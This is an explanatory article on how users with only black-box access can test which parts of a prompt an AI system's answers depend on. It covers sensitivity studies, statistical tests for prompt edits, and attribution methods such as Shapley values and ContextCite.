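# How users without access to model internals can find out what an AI system's answers depend on

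## What users can see, and what it means for an answer to depend on the input

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In most products, the pick is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely token.

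Most people use a language model inside a product. The model and the product together make up a prompted AI system, which people direct with text instructions and do not retrain. All the text that the model receives for one answer is its context. This includes the user's message, which is often a small part of it, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the product puts there and the user usually never sees. It may also include memories of earlier chats, retrieved documents or tool results. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of contexts from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 to 1,047,576 for GPT-4.1. After a strange answer, a person could reread two thousand tokens, which is a few pages, but would not reread a million.

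Users cannot look inside the computation to see which parts of the input text an answer depended on, so they have to change the input and compare the outputs. How well this works depends first on the kind of access they have.

### Levels of access

A person in a chat window can type a message, read the reply, edit the message and try again. The company sets the temperature and the system prompt, and often chooses the model. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation and its expected complexity. Two phrasings of the same question may therefore go to different models without the user knowing.

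An application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software uses the model, allows much more. Someone with a short script can send the same prompt two hundred times, or two hundred variants of it once each, and can usually write the system prompt too. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text. If deleting one sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the log-probability falls from −0.11 to −0.51, and the user can see the change with one call before the deletion and one after. Someone who sees only the text would most likely read "yes" both times, and would need dozens of repeats to notice the shift. Most chat products don't return log-probabilities.

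Researchers who have the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also read its activations (the intermediate values of the computation) and compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in those values. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs.

### Who wants to know

A chat user who has to make a decision based on a single answer wants to know whether it depends on the facts they gave or on how they phrased the question. A prompt writer, such as an employee who drafts the instructions for a company's support assistant, will never read most of the conversations those instructions govern, and wants to know which instructions affect the answers and which inputs cause the instructions to fail.

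A decision can also affect someone who never used the model, such as a job applicant whose CV was put through it. The applicant may not know that the model had a part in the outcome, and would want to know whether a different name or university, for example, would have changed it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prompt Sensitivity Analysis*, a reference page on the technique, lists CV screening among its uses, along with symptom descriptions and investment advice. Somebody with access to the model would have to run the test on the applicant's behalf.

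### Three reasons why an answer changes

Input sensitivity is how much a model's range of answers shifts when someone changes part of its input. It is defined over a range because a model with random sampling can give different answers to the same prompt, some more often than others. To measure the shift, a user first picks an output feature, which is a property of the answer such as "recommends the restaurant". If the model recommends the restaurant in 9 out of 10 runs with the original prompt and in 4 out of 10 with the altered one, the estimated shift is 50 percentage points.

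Suppose a user pastes in some restaurant reviews and asks a model whether to book a table. If they send exactly the same message twice and get a yes and then a no, the difference is random variation between runs. If misspelling "book" turns a yes into a no much more often than resending the same message does, the model is sensitive to wording that should not matter. If they add that they have a severe shellfish allergy and the model stops recommending the seafood place, it is sensitive to content that should matter, and it would be a fault if it were not.

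It is easy to underestimate how much answers vary at random. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about medical treatments together with the abstracts of the relevant clinical trials. Each question had a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"), and a separate model judged how each response read the evidence. Opposite framings led to the same reading in 72.0% of pairs, but asking the same positive question twice did so in only 76.2%. Repetition alone would therefore produce about 24 of the 28 disagreements per hundred pairs. Random variation would explain most of the conflicting answers that a patient would naturally blame on the wording. The framing effect is still real, and it was larger in conversations of several turns, where agreement was 78.4%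 in the baseline and 70.7% under opposite framings.

Rewording a question can also affect answers more than resampling does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated samples of one wording with answers to equivalent wordings, all at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than resampling did. For the small open model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 17.2% for rewording and 6.6% for resampling. Because users can't assume in advance which effect is larger, a fair test needs repeated runs of both versions and a statistical comparison. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied even in hosted settings that should have been deterministic.

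Where to draw the line between wording and content is a judgement that depends on the output feature. Half of the single-turn question types that Yun and colleagues used report somebody's opinion, as in "My family said X worked great for Y", and the negative version reports the opposite opinion. The two versions differ in content, but they should not change how the model interprets the trials, because the trials are the same. If the output feature were the tone of the reply, a difference would be appropriate.

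### Influence, support, and what makes an explanation good

A piece of text can influence an answer without supporting it. The word "not" in "Does X not work for Y?" is no evidence about a treatment, yet it shifted some conclusions. A document in the context may also fully support an answer that the model would have given anyway, from its training. Removing the document would then not change the answer, but a reader who wants to check the answer should still open it.

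Citations can help a user check whether an answer is supported, but they don't establish what influenced it. Yun and colleagues measured how much paired responses overlapped in the trials they cited. Reversing the framing changed that overlap by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the conclusions conflicted more often. A user who checked only the reference lists would have seen almost none of the framing effect.

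An explanation is anything presented to a user as the reason a model answered as it did, whether highlighted words or a paragraph of reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of explanations. Faithfulness is whether the explanation matches what drives the model's output, plausibility is whether it looks convincing to a person, and utility is whether it helps the person with their task, such as deciding correctly whether to accept an answer.

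A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. Suppose a tool highlights "the waiter was rude" as the reason the model advised against a restaurant. The explanation is plausible because a person might have decided on the same ground. If the model gives the same advice just as often without that sentence, there is good reason to doubt that the explanation is faithful. This isn't proof, since another bad review could be having the same effect. A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful, as a display that highlighted forty scattered commas and brackets would be to someone choosing a restaurant. Plausibility without faithfulness is probably the worst combination, because it gives the user unjustified confidence.

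### How sensitive recent models are

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest figures that include frontier models. It compares how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models performed on existing benchmark questions and on versions altered in ways that left the right answers unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the most damaging alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

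| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level damage | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level damage lowers every model's score, whatever the model's size. Clean paraphrase lowers most models' scores very little, though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier. GPT-5 loses more under paraphrase, but it ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses in ordinary use may be smaller. Reasoning doesn't eliminate the losses, however. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss under word-level damage fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

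Average accuracy hides some of the instability, because one question can turn from right to wrong while another turns from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of correctness, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{item}}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{item}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{item}}\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \text{item}]\big)$$

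The first term on the right reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The second reflects how much the model's correctness varies across versions of the same question. A question that the model gets right in every version adds nothing to this term, and one that it gets right in half of them adds 0.25, the maximum. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, whose total was also lower. Each version ran only once, so the second term also includes random variation, and these shares are upper limits on the effect of changing a question's form.

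There is little evidence about frontier models released since then, but it is mostly reassuring. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models 20 short factual questions neutrally, with a promise of reward and with a threat of punishment, and the frontier models stayed highly consistent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used dilemmas such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 prompts and four models, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices. Both tests are easy, because a strong model should be steadiest on short factual questions and a clean rewrite contains none of the typos that hurt GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the most.

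Results from medicine are less reassuring, though they come from older models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. They collected decisions on home care, clinic visits and tests from physicians and from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered three times and the majority answer counted, which reduces random variation. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its score fell by 10 points when the tone was colourful.

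A rewrite may alter the medical facts by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2, while MedGemma, the least accurate to begin with, lost 1.3. The physicians' own change of 0.8 points on this subset means little, because selecting cases this way almost guarantees a small change.

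*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that the share of valid responses from GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models fell from 98–99% to 93–95% after changes of syntax. This is weak evidence because it rests on 100 questions and dated models, and the method's replacements include "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds), which changes the meaning.

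### Where the sensitivity comes from

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models from families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. They measured interactions, effects that words have only in combination. For example, "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word conveys alone. To calculate this interaction, one scores how strongly the model favours the right answer with both words present, subtracts the scores with only "green" and with only "hand", and adds back the score with neither. The researchers then changed letter case and separators in the prompt and recorded how much each strong interaction changed relative to its average size, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (the maximum). Even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was far from stable, scoring 1.27. The least steady, Mistral-7B-v0.3,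 scored 1.75.

Sensitivity tended to be lower in models that were larger, fine-tuned on instructions, or dense (using all their weights for every token), and when the prompt included worked examples. Prompt writers control only the examples, and the first one usually brought most of the gain. Qin and colleagues also found that most of the strong interactions were unstable even when the final answer stayed the same. In black-box testing, then, an unchanged answer does not show that the model reached it in the same way.

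Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. For two prompts with the same meaning, let $\Delta h$ be the difference between their hidden states. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line near the first prompt's state $h_0$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, approximately,

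$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the next token $y$. The change in log-probability can be no larger than the steepness of the model at that point times the distance between the two prompts. An image classifier tends to pull pictures of the same class together as it processes them. In the language models the opposite happened: in Llama 3.2 3B the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the ceiling rose with it.

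A high upper bound allows a large change but doesn't cause one, and a linear approximation is least reliable over long distances. Liu and Chu did force the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity, but that is unsurprising. Their 11 models are mostly old and small, with at most 4 billion parameters. On open-ended instructions, typos pushed the hidden states further apart than formatting changes did, and paraphrases moved them least, which does fit the frontier results. A typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a good paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

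Developers could also try to train the sensitivity away. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained four models on many phrasings of each task and found that the phrasings pull the weights in conflicting directions. Methods that resolve those conflicts roughly halved the variation per example in the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, but showed no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The difference may come from the training method rather than size, because Sadrieh trained the larger two through small add-on modules instead of in full. Steadier answers can also be worse. On one question, the ordinary model was right under some phrasings, but the steadier model was wrong under all of them.

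For people who write prompts, the most useful result in the thesis is that, on average, 54% of the variability within an example came from the pairing of a particular phrasing with that example, not from some phrasings being better in general. A wording that works well on ten test questions can therefore fail on the eleventh, and a model's published average is a poor guide to how one prompt will perform on one case.

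## Testing whether one change to a prompt matters

Anyone who wants to know whether a sentence or a name matters has to test it in their own prompt. The basic test has four steps.

1. Choose an output feature, such as "recommends booking a table", and decide how to count borderline answers.
2. Change one thing in the prompt, by deleting some text, replacing it, rewording it or altering a fact.
3. Run the original and the edited version several times each, with a new conversation for every run.
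4. Compare how often the feature appears.

The user has to choose which feature to compare before reading the answers, because two batches of long answers always differ in something. A user who reads them all first may settle on a difference in length, or in how many mention parking. Each answer has to come from a new conversation because the model would otherwise have its earlier answers in the context.

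It also helps to alternate between the two versions, because a model's performance may vary over time. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.632. It did not drift over the three months, but it rose and fell with the hour and the day of the week. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-run averages and spanned 0.139 points from peak to trough. Someone who ran the original prompt on Monday morning and the edited one on Saturday night could mistake such a cycle for an effect of the edit. The study covers one task on one older model, and the suggested cause, server load, is a guess, but alternating requires no extra runs.

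### What each kind of change can show

Ablation, which means removing a piece of text, tests whether the answer depends on that text. But the removal can also change the meaning or break the grammar of what remains. Removing "shellfish" from "I can't eat shellfish" leaves "I can't eat", which describes a more serious problem, and removing "eat" leaves an ungrammatical sentence. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the odd wording that remains rather than the missing word. Deleting whole sentences is safer than deleting single words, though a later sentence may refer back to the deleted one. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because another passage may carry the same information.

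Replacing a word keeps the grammar intact, but the result depends on the replacement. Changing "the waiter was rude" to "the waiter was brisk" alters the meaning much less than changing it to "the waiter was charming". A shift in the answers shows that the difference between the original word and its replacement matters, so it helps to try several replacements.

Paraphrasing a prompt is the right way to test whether wording matters when content stays fixed. However, a paraphrase rarely keeps the content exactly the same, and someone has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing. If one paraphrase doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that another won't.

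Changing a fact in the prompt, called a counterfactual edit, shows what the model would have answered if that fact had been different. A rejected job applicant wants to know this, and such answers also have legal uses. But one fact can imply several others. A different first name on a CV can suggest a different gender, ethnicity and age, so if the answer shifts after one swap, the tester can't tell which of these mattered. Testing several names of each kind would help separate the effects of these traits. The new fact also has to fit the rest of the prompt. If a tester changes the applicant's birthplace from Lagos to Oslo but leaves their childhood schools in Lagos, the model may be reacting to the mismatch.

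Whether a shift in a model's answers is a fault depends on which fact in the prompt was changed. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) tested heart disease advice with two sets of edits to patient descriptions. Control edits, such as a new patient name, should not change the advice, while target edits, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, should. Using both is a good habit because a model that gave everybody the same advice would pass any test made only of control edits. Phi-3 did best in the paper's comparison when the tolerated false alarm rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

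### How many runs are enough

Suppose a user asks whether to book a restaurant for "two adults", and the model says yes in 15 of 20 runs. The user changes this to "two adults and a toddler", and the model says yes in 6 of 20. The proportions are 0.75 and 0.30, so the difference is 0.45. A rough 95% interval for the true difference is

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

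where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the observed proportions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of runs. The square root comes to 0.141, and the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. The toddler almost certainly matters, but forty runs leave it open whether the effect is modest or overwhelming.

If the user had stopped at five runs each, with 4 yeses before the edit and 2 after, the difference would be 0.40, nearly as large, but it could easily be due to chance. To see this, the user can write the ten answers on cards, shuffle them and deal them into two piles of five. Shuffling removes any connection between the answers and the edit, yet the piles differ by at least two yeses in 52% of deals. This is a permutation test, and the 52% is its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit has no effect. For the forty-run experiment, the p-value is about 1%. Researchers conventionally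 call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%.

Running each version once, as most people do, is close to useless. If one version gives a particular answer 75% of the time and the other gives it 30% of the time, a single run of each will show no difference 40% of the time and a difference in the wrong direction 7.5% of the time. If the edit has no effect and both rates are 75%, the two runs will still differ 37.5% of the time.

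A test with few runs will usually miss a real effect. With those true rates of 75% and 30%, five runs of each version would give a significant result only about 19% of the time. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports similar figures from simulations of how many brands a model recommends. Five runs per version had a 15–19% chance of detecting a large effect, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. All the paper's data concern brand recommendations, Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the protocol, and the current version of the paper withdraws some results of the first. But its detection rates agree with what simple probability gives for yes-or-no answers.

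Żatuchin also calculated how reliably five runs tell prompts apart, on a scale from 0, where the differences between averages are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. The reliability was 0.96 for 250 different questions, but 0.27 for five versions of one question about gifts, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Testing an edit is much more like comparing versions of the gift question, so a number of runs that works for comparing topics may be far too small. Żatuchin advises running a small pilot first. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the number of runs should then be four times the variance between runs of one version divided by the variance between versions.

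Small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%, a user needs nearly 400 runs of each version. Someone with API access can do this with a short script, but it is impractical in a chat window, so chat users can realistically detect only large effects. Where an API returns log-probabilities and the answer is a single word, a few calls can replace most of these runs.

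### Steady answers and harmless rewordings

Repeating a prompt shows how much its answers vary at random, but an answer that stays the same across runs may still change under another wording. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes from a lung cancer dataset and asked for the 20 that were most likely to be true findings. At temperature zero, ten runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical lists. When Riasat compared the lists from two wordings of the request, GPT-5.2's had 17 of 20 genes in common, Claude's had all 20, and Gemini's had only 3.

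The two wordings differed in meaning, however. One asked the models to weigh effect size and statistical evidence together, while the other told them to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence to break ties. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent in the main text but concedes in the appendix that they imply different priorities. A model that follows instructions should change its list at least somewhat, so part of Gemini's shift may be correct, and Claude's identical lists may mean that it ignored the new rule. Claude's consistency was no sign of quality, since under another ranking prompt it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. The experiment shows that a model can give nearly identical answers whenever a prompt is repeated, yet change its answer almost completely after a small edit. It can't show how much of that change came from wording alone.

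Running each prompt a great many times creates the opposite problem, because nearly every edit becomes statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". Across 168,700 runs of each question, the answer was yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them. (The second question is worded slightly differently in their figure's caption, with "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole gap.) The difference is clearly not due to chance, but hardly any user would care about it.

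Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing an edit with a set of rewordings that the user considers harmless. The user estimates the rate of yes answers $\hat p_j$ for each harmless rewording $j$ and the rate $\hat p'$ for the edited prompt, then calculates the gap to the nearest one:

$$T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

The edit counts as meaningful only if $T$ exceeds a threshold. If harmless rewordings of the restaurant question give rates between 65% and 85%, an edit that produces 70% is within the normal range, while the toddler edit's 30% is well outside it. Adding rewordings can hide a real effect, because each one is another chance for a noisy estimate to land near the edited prompt's rate. The method therefore sets the number of rewordings, the runs per rewording and the threshold together, within a fixed budget.

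Responses to the same wording of a prompt also shouldn't be counted as independent pieces of evidence. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten open models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked each shopper whether a product that a customer had described appealed to them. As a check, they split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two halves and compared the responses. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant difference is a false alarm. Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, should have raised false alarms 5% of the time, but in some settings they did so more than 80% of the time, and collecting more data increased the rate. This happened because a given paraphrase tends to push all the simulated shoppers in the same direction.

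A user can treat each rewording of the prompt as one observation. They write the prompt in several ways, make a version of each with and without the edit, and calculate the difference $d_j$ within each pair. If the edit has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The user therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Five pairs are too few to reach the usual 5% threshold, because they allow only $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 3.1%.

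Helm and Priebe found that, for a fixed total number of runs, testing more rewordings works better than repeating each one more times. For nearly every model, 20 rewordings with 5 runs each detected a preference between sneakers and boots more often than 5 rewordings with 20 runs each. The preferred product sometimes differed between models of the same family, so a user who switches models should run the test again.

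### Testing every word of a prompt

Repeating the test for every word makes false alarms likely. In a prompt of 30 words, none of which matters, testing each at the 5% level gives 1.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is about 79% if the tests are independent. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each word here would need a p-value below 0.17%. The toddler result, at about 1%, would miss that threshold, but the same proportions over 40 runs of each version would meet it easily.

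Many answers also don't give an obvious yes or no to count. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which scores each word in the prompt by how much the meaning of the answers changes when a similar word replaces it. The method needs only black-box access to the model and a separate embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

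1. For each word, find a few near neighbours, meaning words close to it in meaning. In the experiments GPT-4 supplied them, usually three per word.
2. Put one neighbour in the word's place and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Sample many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one. The published code uses 40 of each by default.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding.
5. Measure how similar the original answers are to one another. These values form the null distribution, which shows how much answers differ when nobody has changed anything.
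6. Measure how similar the original answers are to the new ones. These values form the alternative distribution. If the swap matters, they should be lower.
7. Summarise the shift in one number, the energy distance, and find its p-value by shuffling the pooled answers, as with the cards above.
8. Average the scores and p-values over all neighbours and over every place where the word occurs, then shade each word by its score.

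If $X$ and $X'$ stand for answers to the original prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ for answers to the altered one, and $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, the quantity in step 7 is

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(X,Y)} - \overline{d(X,X')} - \overline{d(Y,Y')}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. Suppose that answers from different versions are 0.20 apart on average, the original answers 0.10 apart from one another, and the new ones 0.12. Then $E = 0.40 - 0.10 - 0.12 = 0.18$. If the swap has no effect, the three averages are about equal and $E$ is close to zero.

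Rauba and colleagues print this formula with a similarity in place of the distance $d$, which turns it upside down. With similarities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.88, the same example gives −0.18, and a larger effect would produce a lower score. Their code correctly uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. That choice has a consequence of its own. For embeddings scaled to length one, cosine distance is $1 - x \cdot y$, and the formula reduces to

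$$E = \|\bar{x} - \bar{y}\|^2$$

the squared distance between the average embedding before the swap and the average after it. Two sets of answers with the same average but different patterns of disagreement would score zero. The usual form of energy distance, with ordinary Euclidean distance, is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

An example about legal advice best shows the method's purpose. In one prompt, the words describing the alleged crime influenced the model's answer most, as one would hope. In another, the person's name had the most influence, though it was irrelevant to the legal question. Rauba and colleagues present this as a reason to investigate further, which seems right, since a single prompt can't show how often names matter or which names get better answers.

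Their other two examples are less convincing. In a software contract, the influential words included "agreement" and "California", while "product" had little influence. They think this validates the model, but lawyers would want to know how the advice changed, which a score for each word doesn't show. In a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five top-scoring words had a significant effect, and they conclude that the model is stable. But a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few samples. Averaging p-values also makes a non-significant result more likely. If one synonym gives 0.001 and two others give 0.6, the average is 0.40, which hides the first synonym's strong effect.

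The swaps are also a weak point. For a prompt about an executive accused of insider trading, the list of neighbours includes "market manipulation" for "trading" and "her" for "his". The first changes the alleged offence and the second changes the person's gender, so a high score for either word may reflect a change of fact. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the change to the word, but their algorithm omits the division, so a word without close synonyms will tend to look more influential than it is.

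They did vary most of the method's settings. Three ways of measuring similarity gave consistent rankings of the words, as did three ways of summarising the shift. The rankings fluctuated with few samples and became stable as the number rose. But agreement between models was low. GPT-4's ranking had almost no relation to that of any of the six other models, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.14. Different models may well depend on different words, but noisy rankings would also produce low correlations. Running the whole method twice on one model would show whether the rankings are noisy.

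None of this shows that the shaded words are the right ones. Rauba and colleagues did not compare their method with others on a benchmark because, they say, the task is new. The nearest thing to outside evidence comes from their hypothesis-testing paper, where they put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question and compared answers through embeddings in a similar way. With GPT-4, none of four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (someone who judges papers for a machine learning conference) did. That is roughly what common sense predicts, although "child" and "robot from the future" had no significant effect. With the small model Gemma-2-9B, three medical roles had significant effects and no other role did. Across nine models, 18 of 72 tests were significant, where chance alone would produce three or four, so the method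 does detect real differences. It is harder to tell whether Gemma is erratic or the embeddings misrepresent its answers.

The word-by-word version requires too many answers for some users. Testing thirty words with three neighbours each and 40 answers per swap takes 3,600 answers, plus 40 for the original prompt. Users can sensibly treat a dark word as a lead and then test it alone on fresh runs. For the name in the legal prompt, that would mean choosing a definite output feature, such as "advises hiring a lawyer", trying a dozen or more names, and alternating the runs.

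## Ranking the parts of a prompt by influence

The tests so far measure the effect of one edit. Someone who maintains the system prompt of a support assistant may want to know which of its twenty instructions produce the behaviour that customers see. To find out, they need an influence score for each instruction. The three common ways to calculate these scores can give very different results for the same instruction.

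### Three ways to calculate a score

Let $N$ be the set of all segments in the prompt, and let $v(S)$ be the rate at which the output feature appears when the prompt contains only the segments in $S$. Leave-one-out scoring removes each segment in turn and records the drop:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This is ordinary ablation, repeated once per segment.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a jointly earned total among the players. Imagine adding the segments to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how far the rate moves when segment $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

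$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of segments, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. As Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP*, these scores add up to the whole effect of the prompt, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Two segments that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores, and a segment that never changes $v$ gets zero.

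The third way is regression on random ablations. The user removes a random half of the segments, records the rate, and repeats this many times with different halves. They then fit the equation

$$v \approx b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ was present and 0 if it was not. The weight $w_i$ is the segment's score.

Suppose the support assistant's prompt contains "Never promise a refund" near the top and "Do not commit to refunds" near the bottom. The output feature, declining to promise a refund, appears 10% of the time with neither instruction and 90% of the time with either or both. Leave-one-out gives each instruction a score of 0, because removing one leaves the rate at 90%. A prompt writer who trusted those scores could delete both, and the rate would fall to 10%. The Shapley value gives each instruction 0.4, because whichever is added first raises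 the rate by 0.8, the second adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders.

The Shapley value has a weakness of its own, which shows when the two instructions work together in other ways.

| How the two instructions combine | Rate with neither | With one | With both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |
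| Their effects add up | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both are necessary | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Shapley value is 0.4 in every row, even though deleting one instruction leaves the effect unchanged in the first row and removes it entirely in the last. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the rows, but in the last row they add up to 1.6, twice the total effect. It is therefore worth calculating both measures and looking closely at any segment where they disagree.

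Plain regression gives the same scores as the Shapley value when the prompt has two segments. With more segments, the scores can differ because regression counts every combination equally. If the prompt contained three interchangeable refund instructions, each would have a Shapley value of 0.27 and a regression weight of 0.20.

### ContextCite

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known method of this kind for language models. It uses regression, but it measures how probable the model's original response would have been with parts of the context missing, rather than how often a feature appears.

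1. Split the context into segments, usually sentences. The user's question stays whole.
2. Keep or drop each sentence at random, with equal chances.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and calculate the probability $p$ that it assigns to the original response, word for word.
4. Convert $p$ to the logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Repeat with new random ablations, fit a linear equation to the results, and use its weights as the scores.

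The fourth step is needed because a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. A regression fitted directly to the refund rates predicts a rate of 110% with both instructions present. Fitted on the logit scale, it predicts 25% with neither, 75% with one and 96% with both. These predictions are still some way from the true rates of 10%, 90% and 90%, but they are all possible.

For the fifth step, ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. If $y_k$ is the logit from ablation $k$, and $x_{ki}$ records whether sentence $i$ was present in it, LASSO picks the weights that minimise

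$$\sum_k \Big(y_k - b - \sum_i w_i x_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first part measures how badly the equation fits. The second pushes most weights to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite scored all of them after 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine the scores from so few ablations, because infinitely many sets of 98 weights fit 32 observations perfectly, but LASSO can if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was usually small, even in long contexts.

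The Antarctica example is also an easy one, because two sentences mainly determined the response and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone. If both had stated the same fact, a linear equation would have fitted much less well.

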